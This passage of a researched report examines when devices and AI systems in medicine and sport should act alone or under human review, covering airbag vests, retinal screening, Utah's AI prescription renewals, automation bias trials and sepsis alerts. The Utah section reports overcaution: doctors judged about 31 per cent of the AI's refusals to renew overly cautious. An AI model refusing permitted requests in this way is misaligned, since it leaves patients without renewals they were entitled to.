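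Both studies were closely supervised. At home, wearers also eat, stop early or change their settings, which makes it hard to tell how much the algorithm contributes. For *Hypoglycemia incidence and behavioural adjustments during free‐living unstructured physical activity* (2025), Joubert, Meyer and colleagues followed adults in France through a month of ordinary exercise and had them record each session and any adjustments they made.

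A wearer can stop the pump, turn off the automation or eat something sugary. In the Omnipod study, the loop ran 98.8 per cent of the time, with interruptions for pump changes, flat batteries and lost sensor signals. Commercial systems generally go back to a preset rate of insulin when they lose the signal. That rate works for someone asleep but may be too much for someone halfway through a long run.

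### Airbag vests and emergency calls

An airbag vest has to inflate after a rider or skier loses control and before they hit something. A person takes about 200 milliseconds to react to even a simple signal, which is too long. The French company In&motion, which makes airbag systems for motorcyclists and ski racers, says its sensors take 1,000 readings a second and the vest detects a fall and inflates within 60 milliseconds.

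The sensors are mainly accelerometers and gyroscopes, like those in the rugby mouthguard, and many vests add satellite positioning. A motorcyclist thrown over the handlebars rotates abruptly and is briefly in free fall, while one who slides off sideways leans further than any corner requires. The algorithm must distinguish these patterns from hard braking, potholes and jumps. Designers build it from recordings of normal riding and crashes, and In&motion refines its version with data from customers' rides.

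Ski racers' movements are harder to classify, because racers routinely fly through the air and get thrown about without falling. A two-minute downhill run produces 120,000 readings at 1,000 a second. If the algorithm judged each reading separately and made only one false detection in 100,000, the vest would inflate about once per run. The algorithm therefore has to track how the movement develops over many readings, but waiting for more readings leaves less time for the vest to inflate.

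An airbag that inflates by mistake may ruin a ski run or startle a motorcyclist, while one that fails to inflate in a crash leaves the wearer with only ordinary padding. Motorcycle racing suits often carry a second gas charge, so a rider who recovers from a slide or gets back on after a crash still has protection. Manufacturers advertise inflation times but seldom publish rates of false and missed inflations, which makes it hard to judge whether they have set the threshold well. Even an airbag that inflates correctly may not prevent injury. In December 2015, Austrian skier Matthias Mayer became the first racer whose airbag inflated during a World Cup downhill, and he broke two vertebrae.

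The Grand Prix motorcycle championships made airbags compulsory for full-time riders in 2018. The International Ski and Snowboard Federation did the same for World Cup downhill and super-G from the 2024/25 season, although some racers had complained about the fit. These rules require athletes to wear a device that acts on its own. They demand less than rugby's do, because a false inflation doesn't force anyone to leave the competition for a medical check.

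Some airbag vests stop working for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2021, Vice reported that a vest from the American company Klim, which used In&motion's system, would not inflate if the owner stopped paying the subscription. The company said it would first send notices and allow a grace period. Anyone who relies on such a vest needs to know before setting off whether it will work.

After a fall, the wearer of a monitoring device usually has time to veto a call for help. An Apple Watch that detects a hard fall taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and offers to call the emergency services. If she stays still for about a minute, it makes the call unless she cancels. This default protects someone who is unconscious, but it also leads to accidental calls when wearers don't notice the countdown. In 2023, the New York Times reported that emergency dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, had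 received 185 automatic calls from Apple devices in about ten days, largely from skiers who were fine. Many hadn't felt or heard the warning under their winter clothing, so they didn't cancel the call.

### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and untreated damage can cause blindness. Doctors recommend regular checks, but many patients never see an eye specialist. In 2018, U.S. regulators authorised LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), software that checks for this damage without needing a doctor to interpret the pictures. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both retinas, and the software returns a result within minutes.

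Machine-learning components look for signs of disease in the photographs, such as small bleeds. The system combines their results and applies a fixed threshold to determine only whether the photographs show more than mild disease. It then recommends that staff either refer the patient to a specialist or repeat the test in a year. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result. The patient can ignore a referral, and a doctor can still refer someone with a negative result.

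Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system at ten primary-care sites in the United States in a study published in 2018. Among the 819 patients with analysable results, it had a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients have more than mild disease, it would correctly refer 87 of them, miss 13 and unnecessarily refer 84 others. About half the referrals would be correct, which is reasonable because an unnecessary referral usually leads only to an eye examination. The 13 missed patients are more worrying because they go home with a reassuring result and may not come back for a year.

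But a less accurate test may find more disease if more patients take it. In a trial published in 2024, Risa Wolf and colleagues compared AI screening with referral and education in 164 diabetic patients aged 8 to 21. All 81 patients in the AI group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22 per cent of the other group. Still, nine of the 25 patients with an abnormal AI result did not get the follow-up they needed from an eye care provider.

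Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, is considering a new way to pay for such software. In July 2026 it proposed a category of software services for 2027 that would include retinal screening, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began letting residents request prescription renewals from an AI system made by Doctronic. State law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but Utah can waive some rules for companies that test AI under supervision. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

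The patient confirms that she lives in Utah, chooses from a list of about 190 medicines, answers questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It must check for side effects, allergies and drug interactions and ask whether the medicine still works. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. If a case is complex or the information conflicts, it must refer the patient to a doctor, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

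The state planned to reduce human involvement in three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, so the AI serves as decision support. In the second, the AI sends the renewal and a doctor reviews it soon afterwards. In the third, doctors check only a random sample.

Accounts of the Utah pilot differ on the size of the first phase and the extent of review. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says the first phase covers 250 patients, but Nonalgorithmic says it covers 250 requests in each group of medicines, which would take much longer. The state's letter requires clinician review in the second phase, which Healthesystems describes as a review of every renewal among the next 1,000 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check only 10 per cent of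 cases. Even with full review, a doctor would find a mistake late, and with a 10 per cent sample, no doctor would look at the other 90 per cent of renewals.

The pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026. Doctronic's co-founder said the AI did all the work at that point but doctors remained "in the loop". Fierce Healthcare reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. When that doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two accepted the renewal 97 per cent of the time. Doctors considered 31 per cent of the AI's decisions not to recommend renewal overly cautious.

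For every 100 requests, that comes to about 72 renewals, of which the first doctor accepted 65 at once and questioned 7, and 28 refusals, of which doctors supported 19 and considered 9 too cautious. Refusing too often is the safer mistake for most medicines, since the patient can still ask a doctor. But Doctronic's other co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more, which would replace some of the overcautious refusals with wrong renewals.

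These figures measure how often the AI agreed with the company's own doctors, not whether its decisions were right. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If that information didn't show that a patient's kidneys were failing, the reviewing doctor might not know either, and would then make the same mistake as the AI.

Later company data, which Utah journalists obtained for January to September, were less favourable. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, about a quarter at most. The 72 per cent probably excludes requests that never reached a recommendation. In 13 cases, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI over a safety concern, which is more than 2 per cent of completed renewals if all 13 were among them. The company says there have been no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the data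 for the state.

The most serious criticism is that the system may lack medical data it needs. Some of the medicines, including levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, require blood tests. Nikhil Jaiswal and colleagues found nothing in the public documents to show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* (quoted in Nonalgorithmic). Similarly, a pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that the AI can't take the blood pressure of a patient on lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, but a pharmacist can.

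Utah has responded to some of this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make access to the patient's health record a condition of the pilot. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, lists improvements including better use of health records and the removal of one drug. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) counts two drugs.

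In an April letter, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had called for an immediate suspension. The state refused, saying doctors were still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer to the board's worry about the first phase, but it doesn't apply to the later phases.

In October 2026, Utah went further and announced three new pilots. In one, August AI will also renew existing prescriptions, but its system compares each request with data from Surescripts, a national prescription network. In another, Nolla Health can issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Doctors approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance. For the next 400 patients, they review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has sent them. After that, they check at least 10 per cent each month. To move to the next phase, the system's decisions must match the doctors'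 at least 95 per cent of the time, and it must refer every case the rules require.

Nolla's software has more freedom than Doctronic's because it chooses the treatment, but its mistakes do less harm. The likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, whereas a wrongly renewed heart failure prescription could put a patient in hospital. The head of the American Medical Association still objects to AI prescribing by itself and doubts that it can meet the standards required of doctors.

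### What the devices have in common

The table compares the conditions under which these systems act. The row on renewals describes the planned later phases in Utah.

| System | Time available | Certainty of the measurement | Limits on the action | Can someone undo it? | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External defibrillator | Minutes, with survival falling all the time | High in a collapsed patient | Shocks only certain rhythms | No | Chest compressions |
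| Implanted defibrillator | Seconds | Good, but exercise or a damaged wire can mislead it | Acts only above a set heart rate | No | Chest compressions and an external defibrillator |
| Insulin pump | Minutes to hours | Good, with a delay; worse during exercise | Limits on automatic doses | Only by eating sugar | Preset dose; the wearer |
| Airbag vest | Less than a tenth of a second | Uncertain; infers a fall from movement | Inflates a bag | Yes, it deflates | Padding |
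| Eye screening | Weeks or more | Moderate; known error rates | Refers, or recommends another test | Yes, though a missed case may get worse | Eye specialist |
| Prescription renewal | Usually days | Depends on the patient's answers and records | Existing medicines, up to 90 days | Only before the patient takes the medicine | Doctor or pharmacist |

Lack of time is the best reason to let a device act alone. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and people shouldn't have to wake up every five minutes to approve a dose of insulin. The semi-automatic defibrillator is the exception, since it leaves the last step to a person even though treatment is urgent. This works because the rescuer is already beside the patient, can press the button almost immediately, and can see whether anyone is touching the patient.

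People let ICDs and insulin pumps act without asking, even though nobody can take back a shock or remove insulin from under the skin. They accept this because doing nothing can be fatal. Since these actions can't be undone, designers limit them. A pump that gives a little too much insulin can give less next time, and an ICD may try painless pacing before a shock.

When people can't intervene in the individual case, they can still review the system over time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people study many outputs and redesign or retrain the system. A cardiologist who raises an ICD's limit after an inappropriate shock does something similar for one patient. A third form, compliance oversight, enforces legal and contractual duties.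 Utah reserved this role for itself in its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which requires monthly reports and lets the state end the pilot at any time.

Prescription renewal fits the pattern worst. A patient who asks before her tablets run out can usually wait a day for a doctor, so no emergency justifies letting the system act alone. The reasons to automate are cost and convenience, which matter to someone who would otherwise stop taking her medicine. The measurement is also weaker than in most of the other systems, because it relies heavily on what the patient remembers and chooses to say. In the later phases, the pharmacist would often be the only professional to see a renewal before the patient takes the medicine. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a doctor, but they may not have the latest blood test either.

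## Does a human decision-maker improve the outcome?

Letting a person approve or overrule a machine makes sense only if that person improves the result often enough to justify the delay. In elite rugby, doctors have made better-balanced decisions about concussion than they would have by strictly following the test scores. In medicine, clinicians who get advice from AI usually do better than clinicians without it, but in recent experiments they have often done no better than the AI alone, and sometimes much worse.

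### Doctors against the score sheet

*The performance of the World Rugby Head Injury Assessment Screening Tool* (Fuller, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,118 head impacts in elite rugby union between September 2015 and June 2018. The study left out players with obvious signs of concussion. In the cases it included, the effect of the impact was unclear, so the player left the field for the first stage of the Head Injury Assessment, which took ten minutes at the time. A doctor asked the player what had just happened in the match, tested his memory, timed him walking heel to toe along a line, went through a list of symptoms and looked for signs such as drowsiness or irritability. Doctors kept 433 players off and cleared 685 to return. Over the next two days, team doctors diagnosed concussion in 448 of the 1,118 cases.

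The researchers then worked out what would have happened if one abnormal result had been enough to keep a player off. They did this twice, defining an abnormal result first as one worse than the player's own preseason baseline, and then as one outside limits based on a large sample of professional players.

| Basis of the decision | Concussed, kept off | Concussed, sent back | Not concussed, kept off | Not concussed, sent back | Sensitivity | Specificity |
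|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual decisions | 343 | 105 | 90 | 580 | 76.6% | 86.6% |
| Strict use of baselines | 389 | 45 | 408 | 209 | 89.6% | 33.9% |
| Strict use of population limits | 360 | 88 | 208 | 462 | 80.4% | 69.0% |

The middle row covers only the 1,051 cases in which the player had a baseline. If its error rates held for all 1,118, the strict baseline rule would have caught nearly 60 concussions that the doctors missed, but it would also have removed about 350 more players who were not concussed, or about six for each extra concussion caught. The population limits would have caught 17 more concussions than the doctors did, with 118 more unnecessary removals, but chance could explain a difference as small as 17.

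The baseline rule raised so many false alarms largely because of the walking test. Of the 617 players with a baseline who turned out not to be concussed, 268 walked the line more slowly than they had before the season, as would be expected in the middle of a rugby match. Doctors knew this and allowed for it. Of the players with a baseline whom they sent back to play, 61 per cent had at least one result worse than their baseline, usually only one. Doctors also kept off 28 players whose results all matched or beat their baselines, because something else about them suggested a concussion.

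Whether the doctors did better than the rules depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Fuller and colleagues also compared the methods on an overall score that gives the two error rates equal weight, and the doctors did better. But the strict baseline rule is preferable if a missed concussion is considered more than six times as bad as an unnecessary removal. Rugby league has moved toward such a rule by barring its doctors from overruling a SCAT6 result below the player's baseline.

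The study probably overstates the doctors' accuracy. Team doctors made the final diagnosis, and in 63 per cent of cases a team doctor had also carried out the check during the match. A doctor who had sent a player back might hesitate to diagnose a concussion the next day, especially under pressure from the club. Without that diagnosis, the decision to send the player back would count as correct in the table, and the case would count against the strict rules if they had kept the player off. Fuller and colleagues expect this overlap to have made the match-day decisions look more accurate than they were. Players may also have kept symptoms to themselves, or deliberately done badly in their baseline tests so that a later decline would be harder to spot.

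The study compared doctors with scoring rules, not with AI. A rule that acts on any single bad result is crude, and a model that weighed all the results together might have come closer to the doctors' performance or exceeded it. Even the strict rules needed a doctor to notice and record the drowsiness. The study supports letting a doctor interpret a test, but it can't show how well doctors would do if a capable machine had already interpreted it.

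### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should lead them to reject it. It makes human reviewers less likely to do their job of catching the machine's mistakes.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that tested for this bias in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the group with error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage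 points.

A single wrong answer may have had a larger effect than that. If the errors did no harm in the three cases where both groups got good advice, the physicians must have lost about 28 points on each of the other three. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some never saw the errors.

But the trial had no group without AI, which makes its result harder to interpret. The physicians given flawed advice may have abandoned correct ideas of their own, or they may have done as well as they usually do without a chatbot while the others did better because they had help.

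An earlier experiment avoids this problem by comparing the same readers when the advice was right and when it was wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, so even long experience gave only partial protection. The suggestions came from the researchers, not from a real product, and a tool that was wrong in almost a third of cases would be unlikely to reach a clinic.

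Other studies report much lower rates, partly because they count differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw the AI's estimate and could revise their own. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of an AI model in which accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6 per cent of observations. Both figures are shares of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so a very accurate model will produce a low figure even if doctors accept all its advice.

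The balance of good and bad changes is what matters for the patient. In the tumour-cell study, the experts moved their assessments across the decisive 25 per cent threshold 67 times on the AI's advice. Of those changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 introduced one, so on that measure the advice did slightly more harm than good.

### Clinicians, AI, and both together

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, who named up to three possible diagnoses for each of a set of difficult written cases. Participants without AI included the right diagnosis 37.2 per cent of the time. Those who answered, saw suggestions from GPT-5 and then answered again reached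 57.5 per cent. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1 per cent.

Most of the gap between 57.5 and 77.1 per cent comes from correct suggestions that participants turned down. In 178 cases, a participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. Participants corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Only one of 69 answers that were right at the start became wrong after a wrong suggestion. This rate may understate automation bias, because the 69 seem to be all the initially correct answers, including those that GPT-5 confirmed. The trial doesn't show how participants would have fared if half of the suggestions had been wrong, as in Pakistan.

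In the same trial, participants in the AI group were right only 25.4 per cent of the time before they saw any suggestion, compared with 37.2 per cent in the group without AI. The AI group included more trainees, and chance may have played a part. Some participants may also have tried less hard because they knew that help was coming. If so, asking people to commit to an answer first does not guarantee that it will be their best one.

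In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians with access to GPT-4 did no better than those with ordinary references, although the model alone beat both groups. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases to test whether a better way of working together could close the gap. They instructed GPT-4 to act as a collaborator. It produced its own analysis, compared it with the physician's, listed where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticised both.

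Among 70 U.S. physicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85 per cent. Those who gave their own opinion first averaged 75 per cent before consulting the AI and 82 per cent afterwards. GPT-4 alone averaged 87 per cent, not significantly more than either group. (The abstract gives 90 per cent, which appears to be the median.) The AI also reduced the number of very poor answers. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI, but fell in 12.

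In both trials, physicians using the AI did much better than physicians working alone, but little or no better than the AI alone. One reason is that the researchers used written cases. Somebody had already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts, which is much of a doctor's work. An AI that performs well on such a summary might do worse if it had to collect the information itself from a confused patient and an incomplete record. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review of clinical studies in which language models beat the humans in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

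Radiology is a more realistic test because the doctor and the AI work from the same image. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard compared 227 radiologists with an AI model that read chest X-rays. The model was better than 78 per cent of the radiologists at ranking abnormal cases, yet giving the radiologists its results did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave those results too little weight. The results helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the model was confident, and did harm when the model was unsure. Rajpurkar therefore proposed letting the model read the cases it was confident about and leaving the rest to radiologists, who would see its results only when they were in doubt.

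Results like these have made it respectable to ask whether doctors should review AI at all. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises a *JAMA* essay from August 2026 which argues that a physician's supervision may sometimes reduce accuracy. The argument follows from the results on written cases, but applying it to real patients is a large step, and nobody has yet shown that it holds for a whole consultation.

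### What 420 papers have in common

The result of a single trial may depend on which cases and model the researchers chose. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people using generative AI for many kinds of task. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 70 per cent of people working alone.

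Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In these, the human and AI together did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations, than the better of the two working alone. This is a demanding standard because the researchers identify the better one after seeing the scores, while a hospital has to choose before it knows whether its doctors or the software will do better on its patients.

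A 2024 analysis by the same researchers found a similar pattern in 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People and AI together did better than people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. People apparently need to know more than the AI to tell which of its suggestions to use.

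*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the losses were concentrated in decisions rather than creative tasks such as writing, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall effect in either direction. The 2026 update suggests that better models have not removed the problem. It also found that combinations did relatively well when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though it cautions that this comparison can't establish a cause. A separate analysis of 52 health care studies, cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

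These averages provide little evidence about mouthguards or heart monitors, because the 2026 analysis left out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, which would exclude most monitoring alerts. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. The pooled figures would include any errors the agents made in reading the experiments. Still, the result agrees with the 2024 analysis, which people did by hand on an almost entirely different set of studies.

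### Sepsis alerts and the staff who answer them

In all of these experiments, participants sat down to study one case at a time, but a monitoring system interrupts people who are doing something else, possibly dozens of times a day. Hospital sepsis alerts show how much outcomes depend on whether staff respond.

Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. It can kill within days or hours, and early antibiotics improve the chances of survival. The early signs, such as a fast pulse and a raised temperature, are also common in hospital patients without sepsis. Many hospitals therefore use decision-support software that reads patients' electronic records and alerts staff when a risk score crosses a threshold. Staff then decide whether to examine and treat the patient.

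A widely used sepsis model did badly when outsiders tested it. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, had built the model into its product. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation, meaning a test on patients from a hospital whose data had not gone into building the model. They examined 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the threshold they studied, the model flagged only 33 per cent of the stays with sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly left 83 per cent of the others unflagged (its specificity). It flagged 18 per cent of all stays, and 12 per cent of those flags were correct, so staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

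A correct alert is of little use if the doctor already knows. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly. A later study at the same health system, by Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024), suggests that it found so few because much of its apparent accuracy came from data that reflected doctors' own suspicions. When they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the usual test for a bloodstream infection, the model scored 0.53 at ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance. Epic has since released a revised version that hospitals can adapt to their own patients, so these figures describe an old product. The same problem could recur in any model trained on records that doctors have written.

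The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, had a better result. It also uses machine learning, but a clinician who opens the alert sees what prompted it and records whether she suspects an infection. In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues reported on its use at five hospitals, where it had monitored about 590,000 patients. They studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics. Among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than among the rest, after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

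This does not prove that quick responses saved those lives. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients with typical symptoms, who were easier to treat, and later on understaffed wards that gave worse care generally. Some of the researchers also had a financial interest in the system. The study does show that any benefit depended on the staff as well as the software, because every patient in the comparison had received an alert.

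Better evidence came from a trial in Saudi Arabia that Yaseen Arabi and colleagues published in December 2024. They introduced electronic sepsis alerts on 45 wards in five hospitals in a random order, which let them compare wards with and without alerts. Among some 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15 per cent lower with the alerts, after adjustment. The system used no machine learning and only checked three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion) against fixed limits, so an alert evidently does not need to be sophisticated to be useful if staff respond to it.

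Staff ignore alerts for good reasons, since a nurse who carries on with her work will usually be right if seven in eight alerts are unimportant. The resulting decline in response is called alert fatigue. In a 2017 study of on-screen reminders in primary care, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that each additional reminder in a patient's visit made clinicians about 30 per cent less likely to accept one. Lowering an alert threshold to catch more cases can therefore backfire, because staff may respond more slowly to every alert, including the correct ones.

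Rugby avoids alert fatigue by setting its thresholds so high that a match produces about one alert, and by making the response mandatory. A hospital could also require doctors to respond to every alert, but with a system as inaccurate as Epic's first model, this would send them to thousands of patients who didn't need them and take them away from others who did.

Software may also miss what a clinician can see. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, describe two patients whose measurements are identical at a given moment, although one is recovering and the other is getting worse. A model that uses only those measurements gives both patients the same risk score, but a nurse who has looked after them since the morning knows which one is getting worse.

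Most trials are badly suited to detecting alert fatigue, because it develops over time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Automation bias can also grow with use, so a trial that ends after six cases would miss both effects. A doctor who has carefully checked fifty recommendations and found them all correct may barely glance at the next one.

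### Does reliance on AI erode skill?

A person who can overrule a machine today may be less able to do so after years of relying on it. The most discussed evidence comes from a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published the study in August 2025. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI in late 2021, after which some examinations used it and others didn't. The researchers looked only at examinations without AI, and compared the three months before the introduction with the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The 19 doctors were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

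A drop of six percentage points could mean that some patients went home with growths that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less attentive when they worked without AI. But nobody assigned patients at random, and critics pointed out that the centres carried out nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The detection rate with AI was also only about 25 per cent, lower than the doctors had managed without it before. Since AI usually raises detection, this suggests that the workload or the mix of patients had changed. Three months also seems a short time for an expert to lose a skill that took years to acquire, though a habit of attention might fade faster.

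Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that could answer the question. Some doctors would use AI from the start and then lose access to it at a random time, while others would never have it. If the first group then did worse than the second on the same kind of case, using AI must have weakened its unaided performance. The first group could also do better, because people can learn from good advice.

Loss of skill matters most when a person has to take over from a failed system. A doctor has to continue a colonoscopy without the AI if it fails, and an athletic trainer who relies on a sensor would have to work without it when its battery runs out. Loss of skill matters less when the person only approves the machine's recommendations, but someone who has lost the skill is poorly suited to that task too.

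### When review is worth having

A reviewer needs information that the AI doesn't have. Rugby's doctors could see that a player was unusually tearful or slow to answer, whereas the doctors in Utah's prescription pilot saw mainly what the AI had collected. The two opinions also need to be independent, because agreement adds little when one has influenced the other, and this influence is easy to miss. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 was instructed to analyse each case before considering the physician's view. Yet its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of the sampled cases when the physician had answered first, against 3 per cent when the AI had gone first.

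The extra information can come from another machine. In a 2026 follow-up to the Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the chatbot again gave physicians wrong advice in three of six cases. Half of the 72 participants also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic light for each answer, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial can't separate the effect of the light from the effect of the accuracy figure, but it suggests that people can make better use of advice when they know how much to trust it.

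Withholding doubtful advice also helps, within limits. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians diagnosed 63 per cent of cases correctly by themselves but only 53 per cent with inaccurate AI advice. When the system withheld its less certain predictions, their accuracy rose to 62 per cent. But they also missed more patients who had the condition, possibly because they took the lack of a warning to mean nothing was wrong. A coach or doctor could make the same mistake when a mouthguard sends no alert after a moderate blow.

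Reviewers also need enough time to use what they know. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave in to wrong advice equally often with and without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth under pressure. A doctor with ten minutes in a quiet room can add something to a concussion test that a doctor running onto the pitch can't. Expertise can't help with an airbag vest, because the vest has to inflate before anyone could review the decision.

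The 2024 meta-analysis suggests that a reviewer who is better than the AI at the task improves the result, while a weaker one tends to make it worse. Which is better can vary by case, so dividing the cases between them, as Rajpurkar proposes, may make more sense than having a person check them all. The answer can also change as the software improves or the reviewer gets out of practice.

Finally, reviewers must be free to disagree. A trainer whose coach can get her dismissed is not fully free to do so, and neither is a doctor who has to write a justification for every alert she rejects but none for those she accepts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. Reviewers who are free to disagree can also be wrong, as the kidney specialists were when they rejected 93 correct diagnoses. Where one kind of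 mistake is much worse than the other, it can be sensible to allow disagreement in only one direction.

Rugby union's present rule does this. In the seconds after a heavy impact, the doctor has almost no evidence for judging a player without symptoms. During the head injury assessment (HIA), the doctor has time and can talk to the player, and Fuller and colleagues found the doctor's judgement useful at that stage.

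## What do regulators require of alerting and acting systems?

A person who reviews a machine's advice needs enough time and information to catch its mistakes. U.S. law reflects this by exempting some software that advises clinicians from medical-device regulation if the clinicians can check the reasons for its advice. Urgent alerts don't qualify, and neither does most software that interprets continuous sensor readings. The European Union classifies medical software by the harm that a decision based on it could do. From August 2028, its AI Act will also require human oversight of many medical devices that use AI. In both places, regulation depends heavily on what the manufacturer says the product is for, so the same sensor can be a medical device in one product and a fitness gadget in another.

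### Four tests for decision support in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Depending on the risk, a manufacturer may have to register its product, get the agency's permission to sell it, and report injuries. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. To be excluded, software must pass all four tests in the table below. The test names are informal.

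| Test | What the software must do |
|---|---|
| Signal | Avoid acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from sensor systems |
| Information | Display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline |
| Recommendation | Support or advise a health care professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment |
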